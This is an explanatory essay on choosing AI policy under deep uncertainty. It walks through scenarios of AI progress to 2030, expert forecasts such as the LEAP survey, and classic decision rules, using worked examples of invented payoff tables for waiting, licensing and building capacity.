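# Choosing under deep uncertainty when several scenarios are about equally likely

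## Choosing a policy when no one future stands out

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis for choices whose results depend on a future nobody can forecast with confidence. Researchers developed many of its methods for long-range problems such as climate change, and governments now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a ministry may soon have to decide whether to license the companies building the most capable AI systems. The right decision depends a good deal on how capable those systems will be in 2030, which the ministry cannot know.

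Planners usually pick the most likely future and prepare for it. This works when one future is far more likely than the rest. But if there are four futures, each with about a one-in-four chance, a government that prepares only for the most likely one will be wrong about three times in four. A slightly better forecast hardly helps, because even if it puts the chance of that future at 30 percent, the government will still be wrong 70 percent of the time. Some of these mistakes do little harm. A plan for slow progress may work tolerably if progress stops altogether, but fail badly if progress speeds up. So planners also need to know how each option would fare in the futures it wasn't designed for.

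### Four futures for AI

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They concluded that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. Each of these four possibilities is a scenario, a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test plans rather than as forecasts.

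If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly specified jobs, need detailed prompts and checking, and still produce false statements. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off. If progress only slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, while people still review the important decisions. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way once chemists had found the drugs that were easy to find.

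If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems can carry out many month-long professional projects on a computer, with people setting the direction and the limits. Computer chips improved steadily like this for five decades. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can pursue broad goals with little supervision, though robots mostly still lag behind human workers. DNA sequencing accelerated in this way, with its cost falling faster and faster as new techniques arrived.

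The paper ties these descriptions to a trend in the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The length they could manage with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario extends that trend differently.

| Scenario | Assumption about the trend | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
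| Slow | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continue | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days |
| Accelerate | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10 percent in the last row is relatively arbitrary. Nobody can measure that number in advance. AI would reach the Accelerate scenario in 2027 if it were 30 percent, but not until 2034 if it were 3 percent.

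This is one reason they did not choose a favorite. Another is that the evidence on what causes progress is mixed. By one estimate, developers could train a model by 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But the link between computing power and ability is a pattern in past data that may not continue. Trials of AI coding assistants have also had conflicting results. At Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers using the assistants completed 26 percent more tasks in the same time. In another trial, the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, although the developers believed they had worked faster.

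Hobbs and colleagues therefore assigned no probabilities. But scenarios can all be plausible without being equally likely. The specialists the team consulted mostly expected, with low confidence, something in the range of Slow or Continue, but accepted that a much wider range was possible. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* divides the future in a similar way, into five scenarios in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

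The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a later estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put the model's software task length at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the 4 hours that the Stall scenario allows for 2030, so a plateau at the 2025 level can be ruled out. A later plateau is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid progress could continue to 2027 and then level off. For a government choosing in December 2026, Stall therefore has to mean that progress halts near its present level.

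The newest evidence favors the faster futures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years on well-specified tests, mostly because AI models were helping. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

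OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, with humans still central to the work. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on messy real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to predicting the date of superhuman AI from a chart, but a poor argument that progress will stall, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

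The four scenarios may no longer be equally likely, and people who have read the same evidence still disagree about how much their probabilities differ. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He still rejects plans that need more time than that, and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. Even someone who thinks one future is much more likely than the others can have good reason to prepare for them all.

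### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished two conditions that people often conflate in everyday speech. Under risk, people know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. In Knight's example, a steady proportion of champagne bottles burst during production, so the producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, the case is too unlike earlier ones for people to work out the odds from past records.

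AI progress to 2030 belongs on the uncertain side. Progress in aircraft, antibiotics, chips and DNA sequencing followed four different paths, but Hobbs and colleagues picked each precedent to illustrate one scenario, so counting them doesn't give the odds. An official can still write down "25 percent", but has no data to support it comparable to the champagne producer's record of burst bottles.

In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel describe five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. They quote the policy analyst Edward Quade, who considered the kind of uncertainty found in dice and insurance "among the least of our worries" compared with uncertainty about the state of the world and human behavior.

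The term for the harder kind comes with a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- which models describe how the main forces, and so the actions people take, lead to outcomes;
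- what probabilities to give the important unknowns;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Officials considering AI licensing may not know whether licenses would make developers more careful or drive them abroad. They may also disagree about how fast AI will advance and how much delay to useful products is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of disaster.

The definition is broader than Knight's in two ways. It covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so uncertainty can be deep even when everyone involved feels sure. It also covers more than probabilities, so two ministers who both accept a one-in-four chance for each scenario still face deep uncertainty if they cannot agree on what a license would accomplish.

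### Predicting first or testing first

Lempert and colleagues call the standard method of decision analysis "predict-then-act". Analysts list the options, predict the consequences of each, put a value on those consequences and weight them by their likelihood. They then recommend the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues grant that this method is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. They also say it has produced useful results on climate policy, for example on the trade-off between acting early and acting late.

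They object that the assumptions fail over the long term, when a radical invention or a political upheaval may dominate the outcome and nobody knows how likely either is. Asking experts does not solve the problem, because experts regularly underestimate how often events will surprise them.

When the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities, each side in a political dispute can also pick the ones that favor the policy it already wanted. An opponent of AI licensing can argue that Slow is more likely, and a supporter that Accelerate is, both with respectable evidence. The analysis then only expresses their existing disagreement as probabilities. Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that in such conditions, advice based on prediction can undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

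The alternative is to start with a candidate policy, so nobody has to agree beforehand on which future is coming. Analysts test the policy against many different futures and look for those in which it fails. If they find one, they can revise the policy or drop it. A determined search that finds no failures strengthens the case for the policy.

Lempert and colleagues illustrate the advantage with predictions from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some of the 74 predicted well. A reader in 1893 could not have known which ones, but could have asked how a plan would fare under each prediction.

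Lempert and colleagues argue that a conclusion true in every future of a sufficiently diverse set will be true of the real one, but this holds only if the set contains something close to the real future. A more varied set is more likely to contain it, but nobody can confirm in advance that it does. Testing options against the set also doesn't settle the choice by itself. If every option fails in some future, the government still has to decide which failure it would rather accept.

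### Three options in four scenarios

In this example, a government is considering three options. It can *Wait*, adding no new rules and watching events. It can *License now*, requiring developers to get permission to build or release the most capable systems. Or it can *Build capacity* by hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, passing emergency powers and training staff, without yet requiring licenses. The government scores each option in each scenario from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a better outcome for the country. The example and its scores are invented.

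| Option | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 95 | 85 | 55 | 5 |
| License now | 45 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Build capacity | 75 | 70 | 60 | 30 |

Analysts call such a grid a payoff table. Each column compares the options within one future. In Stall, waiting is best because the government has spent nothing on a danger that never grew. Each row shows how one option performs across all the futures. Waiting goes from excellent to disastrous as AI progress gets faster, while licensing is a burden in the slower futures and worthwhile in the faster ones. Building capacity also gets worse results as progress speeds up, but the decline is less steep than for waiting.

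A government that planned for a single scenario and picked the best option for it would choose Wait under Stall or Slow, and License now under Accelerate. Under Continue, License now and Build capacity tie for best. Build capacity is never the sole best option, so a government planning this way is unlikely to choose it, even though it scores at least 60 in three of the four scenarios.

The most common way to use all the columns at once is the expected value, which is the average payoff of an option with each scenario weighted by its probability. To compute it, multiply each score in the row by the probability of that scenario and add up the results. With equal weights, a choice that needs its own defense, every probability is 0.25:

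- Wait: 0.25 × 95 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × 5 = 60
- License now: 0.25 × 45 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 65 = 55
- Build capacity: 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 58.75

Wait beats Build capacity by only 1.25 points. If the government had scored Build capacity at 35 instead of 30 under Accelerate, the two would tie at 60, and nobody can judge the effects of emergency powers in 2030 to within five points.

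The weights matter even more. An adviser who expects fast progress might give the scenarios probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, from Stall to Accelerate. With the same table, Wait then drops to 45, Build capacity scores 51.5, and License moves from last place to first with 58.5.

Averaging also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so that raising a score from 5 to 30 is as valuable as raising one from 70 to 95. A minister who sees the 5 as a catastrophe may not accept that. Wait averages 60 by doing very well in two futures and terribly in one, and expected value, unlike other decision rules, lets the good results fully offset the bad one.

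## What it means for scenarios to be about equally likely

The option to wait ranked first because each of the four scenarios had a probability of 25 percent. A government could arrive at that figure in several ways.

It might know the chances, as a gambler does with a fair die. Further throws would only confirm them.

A group might also give each of four scenarios a 25 percent probability because it has no evidence that favors any of them. One good piece of evidence could then change those probabilities a great deal.

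An official might also have some evidence, but too little for exact figures, and so put the chance of Slow between 15 and 35 percent and the chance of Continue between 20 and 40 percent. Because the ranges overlap, the official cannot say which scenario is more likely, but has not claimed that they are equally likely.

Scenarios are about equally likely when the evidence does not support ranking one clearly above the others. That can be true in all of these cases, but only known chances justify assigning each one exactly 25 percent.

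### Ellsberg's urns

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people treat known chances and missing evidence differently. He described two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player names a color, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the color matches.

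Most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they consider red and black equally likely in both. Yet many would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whichever color they are betting on. No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn for both bets would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

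In the same year, Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, replied that these people are making a mistake. A player can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the unknown urn contains 80 red balls, the chance of winning is half of 80 percent plus half of 20 percent, or 50 percent. Any other mix gives the same result, so the player has no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

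The coin works because every mix that is bad for red is equally good for black. Policies rarely offset each other this way. If the government tossed a coin between Wait and License now, its average score would be 70 in Stall but 35 in Accelerate, so the result would still depend on which scenario occurred.

The urns also differ when the player draws more than once. Someone who bets on red 100 times in the known urn, putting the ball back each time, will almost certainly win between 35 and 65 times. In the unknown urn, they might win nearly every time or hardly ever, because any mistake about the mix affects every draw. A government that bases ten policies on the same guess about AI progress takes a similar risk.

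A single draw can also give information about the unknown urn. Suppose the player considers every possible mix in that urn equally likely, then draws a red ball and puts it back. The chance of drawing red again rises from 50 to 67 percent, while in the known urn it stays at 50 percent. People therefore have good reason to treat the urns differently when they will bet repeatedly or can learn as they go. But for a single bet where they can choose the color, Raiffa's argument is hard to answer.

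### Futures that people can list but not rank

*Classifying and Communicating Uncertainties in Model-Based Policy Analysis* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) sorts uncertainty by how much people can say about the possible futures.

| Level of uncertainty | What people can do |
|---|---|
| Shallow | List the futures and give each a probability |
| Medium | List them and rank them by likelihood, without saying how much likelier one is than another |
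| Deep | List them, but not rank them |
| Recognized ignorance | Not even list them, though they know they may be surprised |

On this scale, an official who gives each of the four AI scenarios a 25 percent chance is claiming that the uncertainty is shallow. Equal probabilities are as exact as any other forecast, though they sound modest.

A small piece of evidence can show whether an official considers two futures equally likely or simply can't rank them. Replacing one black ball in the known urn with a red one raises the chance of drawing red to 51 percent, so a sensible player will now bet on red. But one encouraging test result for a new AI system would not persuade most officials that Continue had become likelier than Slow. If they are as unsure as before, they had not judged the two equally likely in the first place.

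### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. John Maynard Keynes gave the rule this name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and criticized it at length. The rule is attractive for a divided government because anyone who wants to give a scenario extra weight has to offer a reason.

Its main difficulty is that the answer depends on how people divide up the future. In the invented example, an official might reasonably merge Stall and Slow, since AI remains a limited tool in both. Averaging their scores and giving each of the three remaining scenarios a probability of one third produces this table:

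| Option | Stall or Slow | Continue | Accelerate | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 90 | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| License now | 47.5 | 60 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Build capacity | 72.5 | 60 | 30 | 54.2 |

Wait has dropped from first place to last, and License has risen from last to first, though no fact about AI has changed. The rankings changed because the merger cut the combined probability of the two slower futures from 50 percent to 33 percent.

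An opponent of licensing could do the reverse and split Stall into two scenarios, one where developers run short of chips and one where they run short of ideas. If both keep Stall's scores and each of the five scenarios gets a probability of 20 percent, the totals are 67 for Wait and 53 for License now.

Published scenarios raise the same problem. The UK government sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, because the same speed of progress can lead to different futures, depending on other uncertainties. At least one trajectory must therefore contain only one scenario. That trajectory would have a 20 percent probability if the five scenarios were equally likely, but 33 percent if the three trajectories were.

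The same problem arises with a continuous scale instead of a list. Hobbs and colleagues use speed-ups of 3 to 30 percent per doubling. Accelerate arrives in 2034 at 3 percent, in about 2030 at 10 percent, and in 2027 at 30 percent. If every percentage from 3 to 30 is equally likely, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 74 percent, but if every date from 2027 to 2034 is equally likely, it is only 43 percent.

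The way a question divides the future also affects the estimates of people who have never heard of the principle. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people estimating probabilities for a list of categories lean toward giving each one the same probability.

### Two replies

Some defenders of the principle answer that people should divide the future according to its causes. A die's six faces are equally likely because of its shape, so grouping five of them together doesn't give that group a one-in-two chance. For AI, the causes might be continued growth in computing power and AI speeding up AI research. Suppose progress slows if neither happens, continues if only one does and accelerates if both do. If each has a 50 percent chance and neither affects the other, Slow gets 25 percent, Continue 50 and Accelerate 25.

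This at least gives a reason for the weights, which are no longer equal. But the two causes probably affect each other, since AI systems need computing power to do research. Experts also disagree about which causes matter most. The method works best when people already agree on how the future comes about, which they often don't under deep uncertainty.

The other reply is to stop giving each scenario a single probability. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that represents a person's uncertainty as a set of probabilities. Suppose the government will say only that each of the four scenarios has a chance of 15 to 35 percent. If it then merges Stall and Slow, adding their ranges gives the merged scenario a chance of 30 to 70 percent, rather than the one third it would get if the three remaining scenarios were treated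 as equally likely.

The drawback is that expected values also become ranges. Wait scores from 48 to 72, License now from 52 to 58, and Build capacity from 53 to 64. Each option is best under some of the permitted probabilities, so the government needs a further rule to choose between them. It also has to defend the limits of 15 and 35 percent, but allowing every probability from 0 to 100 percent would rule nothing out.

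Probability ranges are still the more honest choice for AI scenarios, because they don't replace missing evidence with an exact number. Equal weights are useful for a trial calculation, as long as the government repeats it with other reasonable ways of dividing the future into scenarios.

### The LEAP survey

In 2025 a large survey seemed to provide actual probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the panel (LEAP) and asks its members for new forecasts every month.

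One question described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The average answers were 28 percent for slow, 49 percent for the moderate scenario in between, and 23 percent for rapid. Slow and rapid were close, but moderate had about twice the share of either.

Respondents to the survey forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote does not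 mean that he has a 55 percent chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal calculated how far the chance of rapid progress could differ from the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". In the example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance and thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36 percent.

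The same arithmetic applies to shares of the panel. If 90 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20 percent would choose it after slower progress, an expert who predicts a 23 percent share must give rapid progress only about a 4 percent chance. If the panel never made mistakes, the same prediction would imply a 23 percent chance.

Some panelists probably didn't notice the distinction. At least one later admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. The institute has since corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

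Ezra Karger, one of the survey's authors, defended the question because the institute can check in 2030 how the panel votes, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question, and titotal recommends asking both.

The survey also offered no scenario in which progress stops. A panelist who expected a stall had to count it as slow, just as the official did when merging Stall and Slow. One of the survey's authors replied to Bouchard that "best matching" was meant to cover such cases, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even that level by 2030 below one in a thousand. An average of views this far apart can be misleading.

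### Averages that few people share

Suppose half of a government's advisers give the four scenarios, from Stall to Accelerate, chances of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. The other half give them 10, 10, 40 and 40. The average is 25 percent for each scenario, although no adviser believes the four are equally likely.

For the first group, Wait is easily the best option, with 78 points against 67 for Build capacity. For the second, the best option is License now, with 59.5, and Wait is last with 42. Every adviser thinks the decision is clear, but averaging their probabilities makes it look close, with Wait narrowly ahead of Build capacity. The government would learn more by asking why the two groups disagree than by refining the average.

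Real experts are also divided, though less neatly. Across the LEAP questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between panelists accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the forecasts, and each panelist's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For example, a quarter of the experts expected at least half the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than about 10 percent.

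### How near-equality expires

A judgment that scenarios are about equally likely can change as evidence arrives, as can the odds in the unknown urn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

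These changes are modest, and AI was progressing faster. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI systems would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In later rounds, experts forecast what would follow from each speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Forecasts like these help a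 government fill in the columns of its payoff table, but not decide how much weight to give each column.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has changed its mind much more sharply. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely changed. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

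They revised their forecasts mainly because of METR's report from inside Anthropic. They used it to estimate that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, which was then less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would fit the description of Accelerate two years early. If the true chance is 50 percent, the other three scenarios can average no more than 17 percent.

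The LEAP panel's dates are far later. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median expert gave 2050 as the most likely midpoint. The panel judged a different milestone and answered before METR's report came out.

Its caution still counts against it somewhat, because recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. However, Zvi warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible.

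By December 2026, treating Stall as just as likely as Accelerate is hard to defend. Continue and Accelerate are still hard to rank. A government also can't copy the November forecasts directly into its table, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The License now option might slow it more than that, and then the chance of Accelerate would depend partly on which option the government chose.

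## Rules for choosing across scenarios

A government that doesn't trust any set of probabilities can still choose by a consistent rule. Economists and statisticians proposed several around 1950, and most need only the scores in the payoff table. In the invented example, different rules lead to different options, so when ministers argue about which rule to use, they are largely arguing about which policy to adopt.

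The table below repeats the scores, with regret in parentheses. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in that column.

| Option | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 95 (0) | 85 (0) | 55 (5) | 5 (60) |
| License now | 45 (50) | 50 (35) | 60 (0) | 65 (0) |
| Build capacity | 75 (20) | 70 (15) | 60 (0) | 30 (35) |

### Five rules

The oldest rule is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who proposed the principle of indifference in 1774. Under this rule, the government weights every scenario equally and picks the option with the highest average, which is Wait, with 60. Good results can therefore fully offset bad ones.

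The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst score alone. Economists call this rule maximin, because the aim is to maximize the minimum:

choose the option with the highest worst score

License now has the highest worst-case score, at 45 compared with 30 for Build capacity and 5 for Wait, so the government licenses. Such caution makes sense against an opponent who sees the government's move and then picks the most harmful response, but no such opponent will speed up AI progress if the government waits.

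The statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets instead of scores. Sinn (1980) also credits Jürg Niehans, who published the idea in 1948, three years before Savage. The rule, minimax regret, has two steps:

regret = best score in the scenario − the option's score

choose the option whose largest regret is smallest

The largest regrets are 60 for Wait, 50 for License now and 35 for Build capacity, so under minimax regret the government builds capacity, even though that option is not the sole best in any future. The rule suits officials who will later have to justify their choice to people who know which future occurred. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016), a paper on energy planning, describes the rule as often used in practice.

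Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed in 1951 to look at both the best and the worst score:

Hurwicz score = w × best score + (1 − w) × worst score

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures optimism. At 0 the rule is maximin, and at 1 only the best score counts. "Wait" scores 5 + 90w, "License now" 45 + 20w, and "Build capacity" 30 + 45w. "License now" leads until w reaches 4/7, or about 0.57, and "Wait" leads after that. "Build capacity" never leads, though it is less than one point behind when w is 4/7.

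Ministers can find their own w by asking what guaranteed score they would accept in place of a policy that will score either 95 or 5, with unknown odds. A minister who answers 40 has a w of 0.39 and should license, while one who answers 60 has a w of 0.61 and should wait.

Satisficing, a term from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough. Its formula needs a standard, t:

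accept any option that scores at least t in every scenario

With t at 45, only License now passes. At 30, Build capacity passes too, and at 50 no option does. Under a looser standard, such as scoring at least 60 in three of the four scenarios, only Build capacity passes. An advocate who has seen the scores can therefore find a standard that favors almost any option, so a government should set its standard before anyone fills in the table.

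### Conditions that no rule can meet together

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the American mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a sensible rule ought to meet and checked the first four rules against them. The study began as a RAND memorandum and appeared in a book in 1954.

All four rules pass the basic conditions. They rank the options without going around in circles, for example, and they put one option above another if it does better in every scenario. It also makes no difference to them how anyone labels or orders the scenarios. They differ on these conditions:

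| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option doesn't change the order of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every score in one scenario changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Splitting a scenario into two identical ones changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

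Adding the same number of points to every option in one scenario can change which option maximin picks. Suppose an ally promises emergency aid worth 35 points if progress accelerates, whatever policy the government has adopted. The scores in Accelerate rise to 40, 100 and 65. Although no option has gained on any other, a government using maximin now switches from License now to Build capacity, whose worst score has risen to 60. The switch may be reasonable, since the aid makes the most dangerous future less dangerous. But if the points already measure how much each result matters, aid that arrives regardless of the policy shouldn't affect the choice.

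Laplace's rule fails the splitting condition, as merging Stall and Slow showed. Hurwicz's rule gives an odd result when the government can toss a coin to choose between policies. When w is exactly 4/7, Wait and License now tie at 56.4. A coin toss between them has its best average score, 70, in Stall and its worst, 35, in Accelerate, so its Hurwicz score is only 55. Under this rule, the government would prefer either policy to the toss, even though the toss can only result in one of them.

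No rule can meet every condition. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorems in a way that makes this conflict clear. Suppose new options must not reorder old ones, and adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one scenario must not change the ranking. Laplace's rule is then the only one that also meets the basic conditions. But it violates another condition, that splitting a scenario in two must not change the ranking.

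A small example shows why only the average score matters when comparing options. One option scores 30 and 70 in two scenarios, and another scores 60 and 40. Since the labels on the scenarios don't matter, 60 and 40 is as good as 40 and 60. Subtracting 30 from both options in the first scenario and 60 from both in the second should not change how they compare. That leaves 0 and 10 against 10 and 0, the same scores in a different order, so the two options are equally good. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals, so the comparison depends only on the totals, or equivalently the averages.

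Critics usually treat splitting as a special defect of Laplace's rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible rule has a similar problem. His proof uses three options in three scenarios:

| Option | First scenario | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

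B and C have the same scores in a different order, so they should be equally good. A and B each have the same score in the second scenario as in the third. If splitting and merging scenarios makes no difference, analysts can merge those two, which leaves A with scores of 2 and 1 and B with 1 and 2, so A and B are equally good as well. A and C must then be equally good. But C has the same score as A in two scenarios and a higher score in the other, so C must be better.

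No rule keeps every desirable property, and each gives up a different one. Maximin, for instance, ranks A and C equally because both have a worst score of 1. Hurwicz accepted a similar conclusion. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how he showed that a few mild-looking conditions, including indifference to splitting, force a decision maker to ignore everything between the best and worst scores. An option that scored 95 in Stall and 5 in the three other scenarios would then be exactly as good as Wait, which few ministers would accept.

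Gustafsson shows that the usual objection to Laplace's rule isn't enough to justify switching to one of its rivals, but he doesn't show that equal weights are right. His proof, like Milnor's, assumes that swapping the scores of two scenarios makes no difference, which is reasonable only when people have no evidence about which is more likely. By December 2026 a government has some evidence that Accelerate is more likely than Stall. It can reject the assumption, but then it has to make some judgment about probabilities.

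### When an option nobody wants changes the choice

Minimax regret's most troublesome weakness in practice is that it fails Milnor's condition about new options. Suppose someone proposes a state takeover of AI development, which would score 0 in Stall, 5 in Slow, 20 in Continue and 90 in Accelerate. The takeover's largest regret is 95, in Stall, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in Accelerate from 65 to 90, which adds 25 points to every other option's regret there.

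| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | 60 | 85 |
| License now | 50 | 50 |
| Build capacity | 35 | 60 |
| State takeover | not on the list | 95 |

The rule's choice changes from Build capacity to License now, even though nobody has learned anything new about licensing, capacity or AI. The choices under the other rules stay the same because those rules score each option separately.

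Removing an option can have the same effect. If the government rules out waiting and considers only License now and Build capacity, the largest regret is 30 for License now and 35 for Build capacity, so it should license. Build capacity has the smallest maximum regret only when the options include Wait but not the takeover.

This would make some sense if the aim were to avoid blame. Critics in 2030 could point to any option the government had turned down, including a takeover. It makes much less sense if the aim is a good result for the country, and it lets whoever draws up the list of options influence the decision. A supporter of licensing might propose the takeover precisely because it would lose.

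Comparing the options two at a time would stop the takeover from affecting the choice between License now and Build capacity. But in some tables these comparisons give no overall winner, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A simpler precaution is to drop options that the government would never adopt, then repeat the calculation, leaving out each remaining option in turn. If the winner keeps changing, as it does here, the regret rule is a weak reason to prefer the option it picks.

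### Harsanyi's remote disaster

The best-known attack on maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers: a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Anyone who follows maximin compares only the worst results, which are a dull job in New York and death in a plane crash on the way to Chicago. They must therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

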